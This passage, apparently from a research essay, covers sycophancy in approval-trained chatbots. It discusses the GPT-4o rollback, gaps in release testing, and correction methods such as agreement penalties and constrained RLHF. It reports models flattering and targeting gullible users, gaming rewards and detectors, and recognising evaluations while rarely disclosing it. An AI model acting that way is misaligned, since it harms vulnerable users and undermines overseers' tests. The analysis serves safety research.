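A judge can also reward a simulator for being too convincing. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge which of two messages a real user had written, on a scale from 1 (certain it was the real user's message) to 7 (certain it was the simulator's). They counted scores above 5 as 5, because in early runs the simulator learned to seem more human to the judge than the real user did. In a later test, 360 people made the same choice. They picked the simulated message as the human one 57% of the time on chatbot conversations, significantly more often than the real one, and 50% on Reddit discussions. A perfect imitation should be picked 50% of the time, so the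 57% suggests that the simulator was exaggerating features that readers associate with people.

### Who is missing?

The tests of realism mostly compare averages. Zhou and colleagues, for example, compare how often simulators and people do something across all their conversations. Suppose that 2% of people's messages are angry. A simulator in which every customer is angry in one message out of 50 matches that figure, and so does one in which one customer in 25 is angry half the time. Only the second simulator gives a policy practice at calming someone who is very upset. Rare groups may also be missing from the human sample. If one person in 500 is in crisis, a random sample of 451 people has about a 40% chance of including no one in crisis.

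The human studies also leave out most of the circumstances in which people become distressed. The 451 participants were pretending to be customers, mostly in English and in the United States, and had no real problem such as a missed flight. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that real users differ in background, patience and willingness to correct a system. The human messages used for training also have gaps, since Gul and colleagues started from the non-toxic part of WildChat, and a filter for toxic language may also remove messages from people who swear because they are desperate. There are good reasons to use such a filter and to keep private conversations about a crisis out of training data, since a simulator could repeat them, but these exclusions still leave the simulated users calmer than real ones.

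Simulations are even more likely to leave out people who give up. Gul and colleagues also dropped conversations with only one user message, because they wanted to simulate longer exchanges. Many of those users probably had what they needed, but some will have left because the first answer was useless. During training, the simulator then lost reward if it ended a conversation before conveying its whole request. That is sensible for a test that has to cover the whole task, but it produces simulated users who keep going however tedious the assistant becomes. Suh and colleagues couldn't observe people giving up early either, because their participants had to complete at least five turns.

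Simulated users who never leave can make the worse of two policies look better. Suppose one policy answers straight away and succeeds 70% of the time, while another first asks five questions and succeeds with 90% of the users who answer them all. The second policy looks better in simulation because every user stays. If 10% of the remaining users leave at each question in live use, only 59% reach the end, and the second policy succeeds with 53% of the people who started. Live use would show this as a fall in completed tasks, but the simulation would not.

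Simulating difficult users is no substitute for simulating gullible ones. A customer who keeps changing the requirements makes the policy's task harder, whereas a user who believes whatever the chatbot says makes it easier, and the policy may exploit that trust. Prompted simulators that accept wrong answers are gullible in a sense, but they are gullible about everything and for no reason, so a policy gets no practice at recognizing when a particular person is frightened or relies on it too much.

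Adding gullible users carries its own risk, because Williams and colleagues found that a policy learns to target them when their ratings are the reward. Without them, the policy can't learn to do this in training, but it also never practises correcting someone who is ready to believe it, and the developer can't see how it would treat such a person. A partial solution is to have the gullible user write the messages and a judge who has the facts supply the reward, so that the policy gets no reward for creating a false belief. The policy can still gain reward from any harm the judge overlooks, as happened in the booking experiments.

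## Why do tests before release miss these failures?

Testing with simulated users is only one way a company can check a new model. In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, by running benchmarks, having expert testers chat with the new version, and trying it on a small group of real users. Three days after releasing the update, OpenAI began withdrawing it because the model had become so sycophantic.

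### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two accounts of the failure. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to the second, from 2 May, the update combined several changes intended, among other things, to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

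OpenAI believes the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably amplified the shift, since it sometimes favours agreeable replies. Memory of a user's earlier chats made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Changes that pass when tested separately can still cause failures when combined. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank reply 0.5 points above a flattering one. One change gives the flattering reply an extra 0.3 points, and an unrelated change shrinks the frank reply's lead by 0.3. With either change alone, the frank reply still leads by 0.2, but with both, the flattering reply leads by 0.1.

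None of OpenAI's release tests tracked sycophancy, although the company's published principles discouraged such behaviour. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Offline test results generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

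*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many versions of the update, and a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores went into the user trial. Users preferred the replies of one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking.

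The two sources differ on how specific that warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. If they are right, the company overruled a much clearer warning than its account suggests.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. It restored a version from late March, known as GG, which was itself one of "the last couple of" updates that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic.

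The reward added in April can't explain GG's behaviour. Earlier uses of feedback might explain it, since OpenAI's first account describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models. Causes unrelated to ratings, such as the choice of models that write the training examples, might also explain it.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user metrics look good. It also promised to give expert testers' impressions more weight, add an opt-in "alpha" phase for some releases, and explain the known limitations of each update. It planned to keep using feedback but to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, and it did not promise in either account to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

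OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and said in its documentation that it had made significant advances in minimising sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe GPT-5 as less validating. But in October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

### A trial with the same error as the reward

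Suppose a user's approval of a reply is the sum of two parts, how much the reply helps and a bonus for flattery:

$$\text{approval}=h+f$$

Training on approval can raise either part. If it lowers *h* by 0.1 and raises *f* by 0.3, a trial that compares approval for the old and new versions will find an improvement of 0.2. Adding more users makes that estimate more precise, but the trial still measures the change in approval rather than the change in *h*.

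The higher return rate for HH may have been weaker evidence in its favour than it seemed, because flattery can make people both rate a chatbot highly and come back to it. Ratings and return rates may therefore both be wrong for the same reason, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between ratings and, say, a check of whether the advice was correct.

Choosing the winner of such a trial also adds optimisation pressure. Suppose five candidate versions are equally helpful, but their flattery bonuses vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On average, the version with the highest approval will score about 0.12 points above the group's mean, entirely because of flattery. A second trial would confirm its lead, because users really do prefer it.

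A trial can expose this error if it measures something that flattery doesn't raise. Testers could choose questions with known answers and have the model discuss them with users who believe a wrong one, or they could have an independent reader who has the relevant facts judge a sample of conversations. Meta's live trial of its character model caught a bad version partly because it measured what users did, while the model's main reward came from annotators' comparisons.

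A dedicated sycophancy test would probably have caught HH. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. HH flattered people indiscriminately, and told one user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. But a policy that gives bad advice only to selected users can pass such a test, as the targeting experiments showed.

### Harm to 2% of users

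A rising average user rating can hide severe harm to a small group. For example, an update could make a chatbot slightly better for 98% of users while giving the other 2% dangerous advice.

| | Before the update | After, if the harmed users dislike it | After, if the harmed users like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average rating from 98% of users** | 7.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| **Average rating from the other 2%** | 7.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
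| **Overall average** | 7.0 | 7.12 | 7.24 |

Even if everyone in the harmed group gave the lowest possible rating, the overall average would still rise to 7.08. A developer can catch the harm in the middle column by comparing ratings by group. In the right-hand column, that comparison would make the update look best for the people it harms, so the developer needs a separate measure of harm, such as an expert review of the conversations.

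The developer also has to know which groups to compare. Age and country are easy to record, but the people at risk may share something that no one thought to record, such as a recent bereavement. Counting seriously harmful conversations across all users avoids having to define the group in advance, but requires a large sample.

After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. These figures don't show that the chatbot caused anyone's condition, and some mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company may be understating the number at risk.

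Suppose an update raised the first figure from 0.07% to 0.10%. In a trial with 10,000 users on each version, the developer would expect about seven cases with the old version and ten with the new one, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 100,000 users on each, the developer would expect 70 and 100 cases, which differ by only about 2.3 standard errors. A small trial can therefore show that most people like a model without showing whether it puts more people in danger.

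### Drift in long conversations

Many tests grade only one reply to one message. Suppose two models each have a 0.1% chance of giving a dangerous reply to the first message, and each reply is independent. If the first model's chance stays the same, about 5% of its 50-turn conversations will contain at least one dangerous reply. If the second model's chance rises steadily to 2% by the fiftieth turn, about 41% of its conversations will. A single-turn test would give the same result for both models.

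The chance could rise because a model's earlier replies become part of the text it responds to. Meta's character model copied the style of its own previous turns, and agreement may build up in a similar way. A user who gets a little encouragement for an odd theory may also state it more confidently next time, which makes further encouragement a more natural reply.

After the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. That October, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at a Stanford University lab found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems and at giving advice suited to a particular condition. However, Nina Vasan, the lab's director, said GPT-5 could not pick up harmful patterns over many exchanges. OpenAI told reporters it had since made its safeguards more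 reliable in long conversations.

Longer tests can reveal weaknesses that don't show up in individual replies. A useful test would run the same situation for 5, 20 and 80 turns and have the judge read the whole transcript, because a small step towards a delusion may look harmless by itself. Such tests usually need simulated users, so differences between simulated and real users limit what the tests can prove.

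OpenAI draws a similar lesson from agents that work on long tasks. It says tests are most useful when they match the length of real use.

### Harm after the rating

A user who quits a job on a chatbot's advice may not learn that the advice was bad until their rating of it has entered the training data and the trial has ended.

OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction addresses part of this problem, because a person who discovers the mistake can lower a later rating. But someone who has grown dependent on the chatbot may stay satisfied, and someone it harmed may have left before the company asks. A follow-up survey therefore has to include people who stopped using the product, with questions about their lives as well as their opinion of it.

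OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of this kind with 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. The study tested whether ChatGPT's humanlike voice mode affected emotional well-being and found that it made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This is only a correlation, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often. But if a trial treated frequent use as success, these people's results would look the best.

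Following users for a month before each release would slow down a company that updates its model often. OpenAI released five major GPT-4o updates in roughly a year, or about one every ten weeks. It could avoid the delay by keeping a random 1% of users on the old version and comparing the two groups later. One percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users is 8 million people. In a group that size, a rise in signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.08% would mean 6,400 cases instead of 5,600, far more than chance would explain. But the other 99% would already have been using the new version by the time the comparison showed the rise.

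### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which makes newer tests harder to trust. This doesn't explain why OpenAI missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o, because there was no sycophancy test for the model to recognise.

Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within months.

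Checking a model's replies for comments about being tested misses most cases in which the model recognizes a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes more recent pre-release testing, which indicates that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

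Telling models that they are being tested can change some models' behaviour more than others'. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task built to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results, which came from a couple of days' work, very tentative.

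In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found that six models did worse in agent safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct objective and telling it an incorrect one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. A model's guess about what a test measures may therefore affect its results more than whether it recognises the test.

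These experiments concern cheating and the safety of agents, not flattery. But the purpose of a standard sycophancy test, in which a user suggests a wrong answer to a quiz question, is easy to guess. A good score on such a test is weak evidence of how the model will respond to someone who mentions a bad investment halfway through a conversation about a divorce.

Test scores are also hard to correct for this effect. In its analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

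More realistic tests help. AISI built a test environment that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company. Models considered the possibility of a test much less often there than in Petri, a public testing tool from Anthropic.

### Replaying real conversations

Another way to make a test realistic is to use past messages from real users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Two of them, Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, had also worked on the targeting experiments.

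The team takes de-identified conversations with the current model, cuts each off after a randomly chosen user message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new kinds. After release, the team applies the same graders to live conversations to check its forecasts.

The researchers had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use to measure how easy these replays were to recognise. It classified 98.9% to 100% of conversations from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.12% of replays and 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning relied mostly on obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

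Replays also forecast large changes in behaviour fairly well. Across three releases, the team looked at kinds of prohibited content whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replays correctly predicted whether the frequency would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, replays did no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

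One of the wrong forecasts is especially relevant to chatbots that seek approval. The team predicted that GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional reliance in 10.6 of every 100,000 replies, slightly below the previous model's 12.6, but the real rate was 32.1. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to technical differences between the replays and the live product, which may explain this one too. But the method would also miss reliance that builds up through the new model's own replies, because the old model wrote all the earlier replies. The team simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

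OpenAI would probably have found the problem if it had replayed conversations with HH and had an independent grader check for flattery, because users' approval would no longer have affected the score. The grader still has to check for the right problem, and the 20 categories in the GPT-5.4 forecasts include emotional reliance but not sycophancy. Rare harms are harder to find, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million.

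Outside researchers can run a rougher version on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that its predictions for recent OpenAI models were off by a factor of roughly three on average. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so this version is poorly suited to finding drift that develops slowly over a conversation.

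### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small group and expands access only if the results are good. OpenAI's user trial was already such a stage, and HH passed it. The failure became obvious only after the full release, when users complained publicly about being called geniuses. Thumbs ratings and return rates can't capture a complaint like that. The promised alpha phase could collect such comments, but volunteers who enjoy testing new models may differ from people who rely on a chatbot for comfort.

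Earlier warnings had come by email in March 2025, when Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a surge of messages from people who believed ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. The company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for psychological distress. OpenAI has since begun searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

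A more recent case shows how an early stage can improve later tests. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after several incidents, then turned the failures into new tests. It found that improving the model's results on those tests also made its behaviour safer in real use. This method depends on someone noticing the failure first. An employee can report an agent that breaks a rule, but someone persuaded by a chatbot to stop speaking to their sister may not see anything wrong.

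## Can the reward be corrected or bounded?

Better tests might have stopped OpenAI from releasing HH, but a reward based on thumbs-up ratings could have favoured flattery again in the next round of training. A company that wants to keep learning from its users can optimise less strongly for their approval, or change how much reward it gives for that approval.

### Training less hard

The KL penalty and early stopping limit how far the policy moves from its starting point, but neither changes which replies score higher. In the earlier example, training at a pressure of 4 raised endorsement of a false belief from 30% to 76%. Training at half that pressure still raises it to 54%. The lower pressure would also reduce the gain in a useful habit, such as showing the steps of a calculation, by the same amount if that habit had the same starting rate and reward advantage.

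A KL penalty keeps the trained policy close to the starting policy, so its usefulness also depends on how good the starting policy is. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) notes that such penalties can work well for language models when the reference policy is already good. If the starting policy is sycophantic, the penalty makes it harder to train the sycophancy away.

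Developers who monitor the average KL distance can miss a large change that affects few users. Suppose a policy's chance of giving harmful advice rises from 0.1% to 99% for 2% of users and stays the same for everyone else. The average distance is then about 0.14, roughly the same as if endorsement had risen from 30% to 55% for every user, so a limit on the average could not distinguish the two changes.

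Approval is a poor guide for early stopping because it can keep rising while advice gets worse. An independent measure of accuracy is better, but side effects may appear before accuracy peaks. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on arithmetic word problems for 20 steps and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. Features that had correlated with reward at the start generally grew stronger, but levelled off after three to five steps, while the model's accuracy kept improving. Stopping at step five would have kept these changes and missed the later gains in accuracy. The researchers didn't identify what the features represented, so the experiment doesn't show that harmful traits also appear this early.

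### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward itself. Let *A* be 1 if a reply endorses the user's belief and 0 if it doesn't. For messages that express a false belief, they require that training doesn't make endorsement more common:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[A(x,y)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[A(x,y)]$$

Many policies meet this condition, including one that never agrees with anybody. Shapira and colleagues choose the one closest, in KL distance, to the policy that ordinary training would have produced. They prove that there is exactly one, and that a developer can reach it by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every endorsing reply:

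$$r_{\mathrm{corr}}=r-\lambda A,\qquad \lambda=\max\Big\{0,\;\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

As before, β is the optimisation pressure, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average weights e^(β*r*) of endorsing and correcting replies. If endorsing replies always receive a reward of 1 and correcting replies always receive 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 at any pressure, which removes the advantage of endorsing. If correcting replies already have the higher average weight, the penalty is zero and training proceeds as usual.

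When rewards vary within groups, the right penalty depends on the pressure. In the earlier example of rare, charming flattery, 5% of agreeing replies earned 5 points, the rest earned 0, and every correction earned 1. No penalty is needed at a pressure of 0.2, but the penalty should be about 1.1 points at a pressure of 1 and about 3.3 at a pressure of 4. A developer who sets the penalty in a trial run at low pressure and then trains at higher pressure will set it too low.

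The penalty keeps the rate of endorsements constant but doesn't stop them from becoming more persuasive. It lowers the reward for every endorsing reply by the same amount, so training still favours the charming ones. At a pressure of 1, with the correct penalty, the policy endorses the false belief 30% of the time, the same as at the start, but the share of those endorsements that are charming rises from 5% to 89%. Holding the rate at its starting level also leaves in place whatever sycophancy the starting policy had.

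A separate penalty for each message would take too much computation and might not generalise to new messages. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all messages with false beliefs. This penalty holds endorsement constant only on average, so sycophancy about medicine could rise if sycophancy about history fell.

They did not test their penalty, but they cite 2024 experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-*N* selection. In theory, the main advantage of the minimal version is that it preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one, but nobody has yet measured whether it does.

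### Endorsements that the detector misses

To apply the penalty, a developer needs to know whether the user's belief is false and whether the reply endorses it. Penalising all agreement would also punish a chatbot for confirming that a user has added up a bill correctly. Endorsement can be hard to recognise because a reply can support a belief by leaving things out. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model judge or a small classifier, but warn that a chatbot trained against either may exploit its errors.

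Suppose the detector catches nine endorsements in ten and misses the most indirect ones. Training at a pressure of 4 with the half-point penalty then has this effect:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **Endorsements the detector catches** | 27% | 23% |
| **Endorsements the detector misses** | 3% | 19% |
| **All endorsements** | 30% | 41% |

This is much better than the 76% that training would produce without a penalty. But a developer who measures progress with the same detector would see sycophancy fall even though it had risen by 11 percentage points.

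### Weighted sums and hard limits

The agreement penalty corrects one known fault. A broader approach is to train on several rewards at once, as Meta did when it combined predicted hearts with helpfulness and safety. Let *u* be user approval and *c* the harm a reply does, as estimated by a separate model. Leaving out the KL penalty, the developer can maximise a weighted sum

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\,[\,u-\nu c\,]$$

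where ν is a fixed weight, or set a limit *d* on average harm:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[u]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\le d$$

If the reward is a weighted sum of approval and harm, a policy can increase its reward by giving harmful replies that gain enough approval. For example, if the penalty for each percentage point of harmful replies equals 0.2 points of approval, the reward rises whenever an additional percentage point raises approval by more than 0.2 points. The alternative is to limit harmful replies to 1%, regardless of how much approval they gain.

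| Policy | Approval | Harmful replies | Weighted score | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frank** | 6.0 | 1% | 5.8 | Yes |
| **Indulgent** | 6.5 | 3% | 5.9 | No |
| **Very indulgent** | 7.5 | 6% | 6.3 | No |

The weighted sum selects the very indulgent policy, and the limit selects the frank one. Raising the penalty weight to 0.35 would make the weighted sum select the frank policy here, but a later version that earned an approval of 9 with 6% harmful replies would again score higher. To set the weight, the developer has to guess in advance how much approval a policy can gain from harmful replies. A limit rules out any policy that exceeds it, however much approval that policy earns.

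This may help explain why safety violations rose at Meta although the weight on safety stayed the same. Han and colleagues found that safety and predicted hearts were negatively correlated.

### The Lagrange multiplier

Training algorithms need a single number to maximise, so developers turn the limit into a penalty whose size changes during training. In the form that *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives, with approval in place of helpfulness, the quantity is

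$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\,[\,u-\lambda(c-d)\,]$$

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the weight on harm. The policy is trained to maximise this weighted sum, while a second update raises λ when average measured harm is above the limit and lowers it when harm is below. In the table, the frank policy scores highest once λ exceeds 0.3, and the algorithm can find that value without anyone having to guess it.

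*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images, updates the logarithm of the multiplier λ, so λ stays positive. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ at 1, an average cost two points over the limit raises λ to about 1.22, and a cost two points under the limit lowers it to about 0.82.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, first combined this method with learning from human feedback. Annotators compared replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked a reply as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. The cost model scores harmful replies above zero and harmless ones below zero, so zero is a natural limit.

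After three rounds of training Alpaca-7B, a small open model, harmful replies on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45% by the annotators' labels. People also rated the final model as much more helpful than the original. The researchers added new attack prompts before the second and third rounds, so the improvement can't be attributed to the constraint alone.

Comparing the method with fixed weights isolates its effect better. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. The lowest and highest improved one goal at the expense of the other, and the middle weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the adjustable multiplier. GPT-4 judged this comparison, and a weight between those tested might have done better. The adjustable multiplier still has a clear practical advantage, because a developer can state an acceptable level of harm more easily than an exchange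 rate between harm and approval.

### A limit on the average

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every reply to have a cost of zero or less. They settled for limiting the average cost because guaranteeing the safety of every possible reply is hard with reinforcement learning. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the same reason for using an average.

A limit on average cost lets very safe replies make up for dangerous ones. Suppose a policy's replies to 98% of users have a cost of −0.1, and its replies to the other 2% have a cost of 4. The average is about −0.02, which satisfies the limit. Williams and colleagues found policies with this pattern, which gave good advice to most users and harmful advice to a few. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines safety for each reply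 separately, and by that definition the policy in this example is unsafe for 2% of its users.

Counting harmful replies instead of averaging their scores prevents this kind of compensation, but a 2% limit on harmful replies would still allow all the harm to fall on the same people. Separate limits for each group of users would help if the developer knew which groups to protect.

Later methods strengthen the constraint in other ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that the trained model meets its limit with high probability. This protects against a model that meets the limit only by luck in a small sample, but not against harm that the cost model fails to detect. In *Safe RLHF*, the cost model trained on data from all three rounds misclassified about 14% of test replies as safe or unsafe. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment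 via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a successor called RAD, which is more promising for rare, severe harm because it constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates a reply. This avoids some of the training that *Safe RLHF* requires for its reward model, cost model and policy.

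One objective can also combine several goals. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives fixed weights to goals a developer is willing to trade off and adjustable multipliers to goals with a required minimum. For a chatbot, warmth could have a fixed weight, while accuracy and safety could each have a required minimum.

A chat company could also maximise independently judged quality while requiring user approval to stay above a minimum. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) includes an experiment that sets a similar minimum for helpfulness. A rude or useless policy would fall below the minimum, but once a policy was above it, more flattery would add no reward. The minimum would have to be low enough for a frank policy to reach, since otherwise the multiplier on approval would keep rising and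 push the policy towards flattery.

The evidence for constraints comes mainly from annotators' judgements of single replies. Dai and colleagues studied only single-turn conversations and left longer ones for future work. The 2026 experiment that set a minimum for helpfulness used the related PKU-SafeRLHF dataset and the same model, Alpaca-7B. A limit that holds for each reply may not hold over a three-month friendship with a chatbot.

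### Auditing the ratings

Constraints limit the consequences of flawed ratings. A developer can also look for the flaws. The usual quality check is whether raters agree with each other, and asking clearer questions improves agreement. In *Safe RLHF*, annotators agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference.

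Agreement between raters can rise because they share a bias. Suppose raters would normally split evenly between a soothing reply and a frank one, so two of them agree half the time. If tiredness makes 70% of them choose the soothing reply, two raters agree 58% of the time, and the ratings score higher on a quality check based on agreement. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that such checks don't remove this kind of bias. They propose auditing the data and trained models for signs of it, but haven't yet reported results. They also point out that datasets usually lack the records an auditor would want, such as how long a rater had been working and what they had just read.

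An auditor can instead examine how the ratings change the model during training, using a single-step counterpart of the covariance formula for a fully trained policy. Soubki and colleagues show that the change in any trait of a model's replies over one training step equals the covariance between how strongly each reply shows the trait and how much the step multiplied that reply's probability. Biologists use the same formula, the Price equation, to describe how natural selection changes a population. To apply it, an auditor samples replies from the current model, scores them for the trait and calculates how much more or less likely the updated model is to write each one.

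An experiment tested this on a model with half a billion parameters that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included someone else's suggested answer, and only correct answers earned a reward. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test after training. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end of training. The covariance estimates came within 0.033 of the measured changes.

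A reward for correctness can therefore teach a model to defer to people if those people are usually right. Deferring is partly a sensible strategy for a tiny model that is bad at arithmetic, so the result doesn't show that a capable chatbot would follow suggestions so blindly. But it suggests that a perfect reward isn't enough. Developers also need to train on conversations in which the user is wrong and check how the policy handles them.

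The method accounts for changes from one saved version of a model to the next but doesn't forecast them. Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout training and suggest penalizing any trait that grows, though they did not test such a penalty. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A company that combines hearts with several other rewards could use this framework to find which one to change.

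### Repairing a faulty reward

Once an audit finds a fault, the developer can replace the reward or correct only the faulty part. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues take the second approach. They train a policy on the faulty reward and compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy. They use the preferred behaviour in each pair to learn a correction, which they add to the original reward. They then train a new policy and repeat the process.

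The method changes the original reward as little as possible. When the original reward ranks a pair of behaviours correctly, training keeps the correction close to zero. When the ranking is wrong, the method tries to lower the score of the worse behaviour before raising the score of the better one. For Meta's needless goodbyes, it would ideally reduce the reward for saying goodbye to someone who had just said hello and leave the rest of the heart reward unchanged.

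The researchers tested the method on four simulated control problems, including insulin dosing and motorway traffic. In another, an agent had to water tomatoes in a small grid, but it could earn the same reward by standing on a sprinkler tile that made every tomato look watered. The repaired rewards produced policies that matched or beat those from all the other methods, and usually needed fewer comparisons. They beat a method that kept the faulty reward and limited how far the policy could move from the reference.

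These results don't transfer easily to conversation. The simulated judge based its preferences on the true goal, so it knew which tomatoes were really dry. A user who believes a false booking confirmation doesn't have that knowledge, and comparing two conversations won't reveal the error. The comparisons would have to come from someone who knows whether the booking was made. In the insulin problem, longer training on the corrected reward also eventually made the policy worse.

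### Using feedback only to find faults

A company can use ratings to choose which conversations to review, rather than as a reward, so that the policy isn't rewarded for pleasing users. A thumbs-down would send the conversation to a reviewer, who would decide whether the reply was wrong and correct it if so. For example, if a tenant marks down a chatbot's answer about a deposit and the reviewer finds it correct, nothing changes, but if the chatbot misread the lease, the corrected reply becomes a training example.

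Negative feedback seems useful. Han and colleagues found that new Meta users had 7% lower odds of still being active in the second week when the share of their first-day messages with a thumbs-down was ten percentage points higher. But people don't complain about harmful replies they enjoyed, so reviewers would also need to read a random sample of conversations that users liked. If 2% of those conversations contained dangerous encouragement, a sample of 1,000 would include about 20 of them.

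Han and colleagues suggest another use that doesn't require training on hearts. Their model's predictions closely tracked the hearts that new versions received, so the company could use them to block a release that users would like less. They recommend combining this with separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

Blocking releases based on user approval still optimises for approval to some extent, as choosing the winner of a user trial does. Suppose new versions are as helpful as the current one but vary in flattery, which changes their approval with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. If the company rejects every version that users like less than the current one, added flattery raises approval by an average of 0.08 points in the versions that pass. After ten releases, each compared with the one before, the total increase is about 0.8 points. A fixed minimum based on an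 old version's approval would largely prevent this, because it would rarely reject anything once approval was comfortably above it.

### Penalising what the model admits

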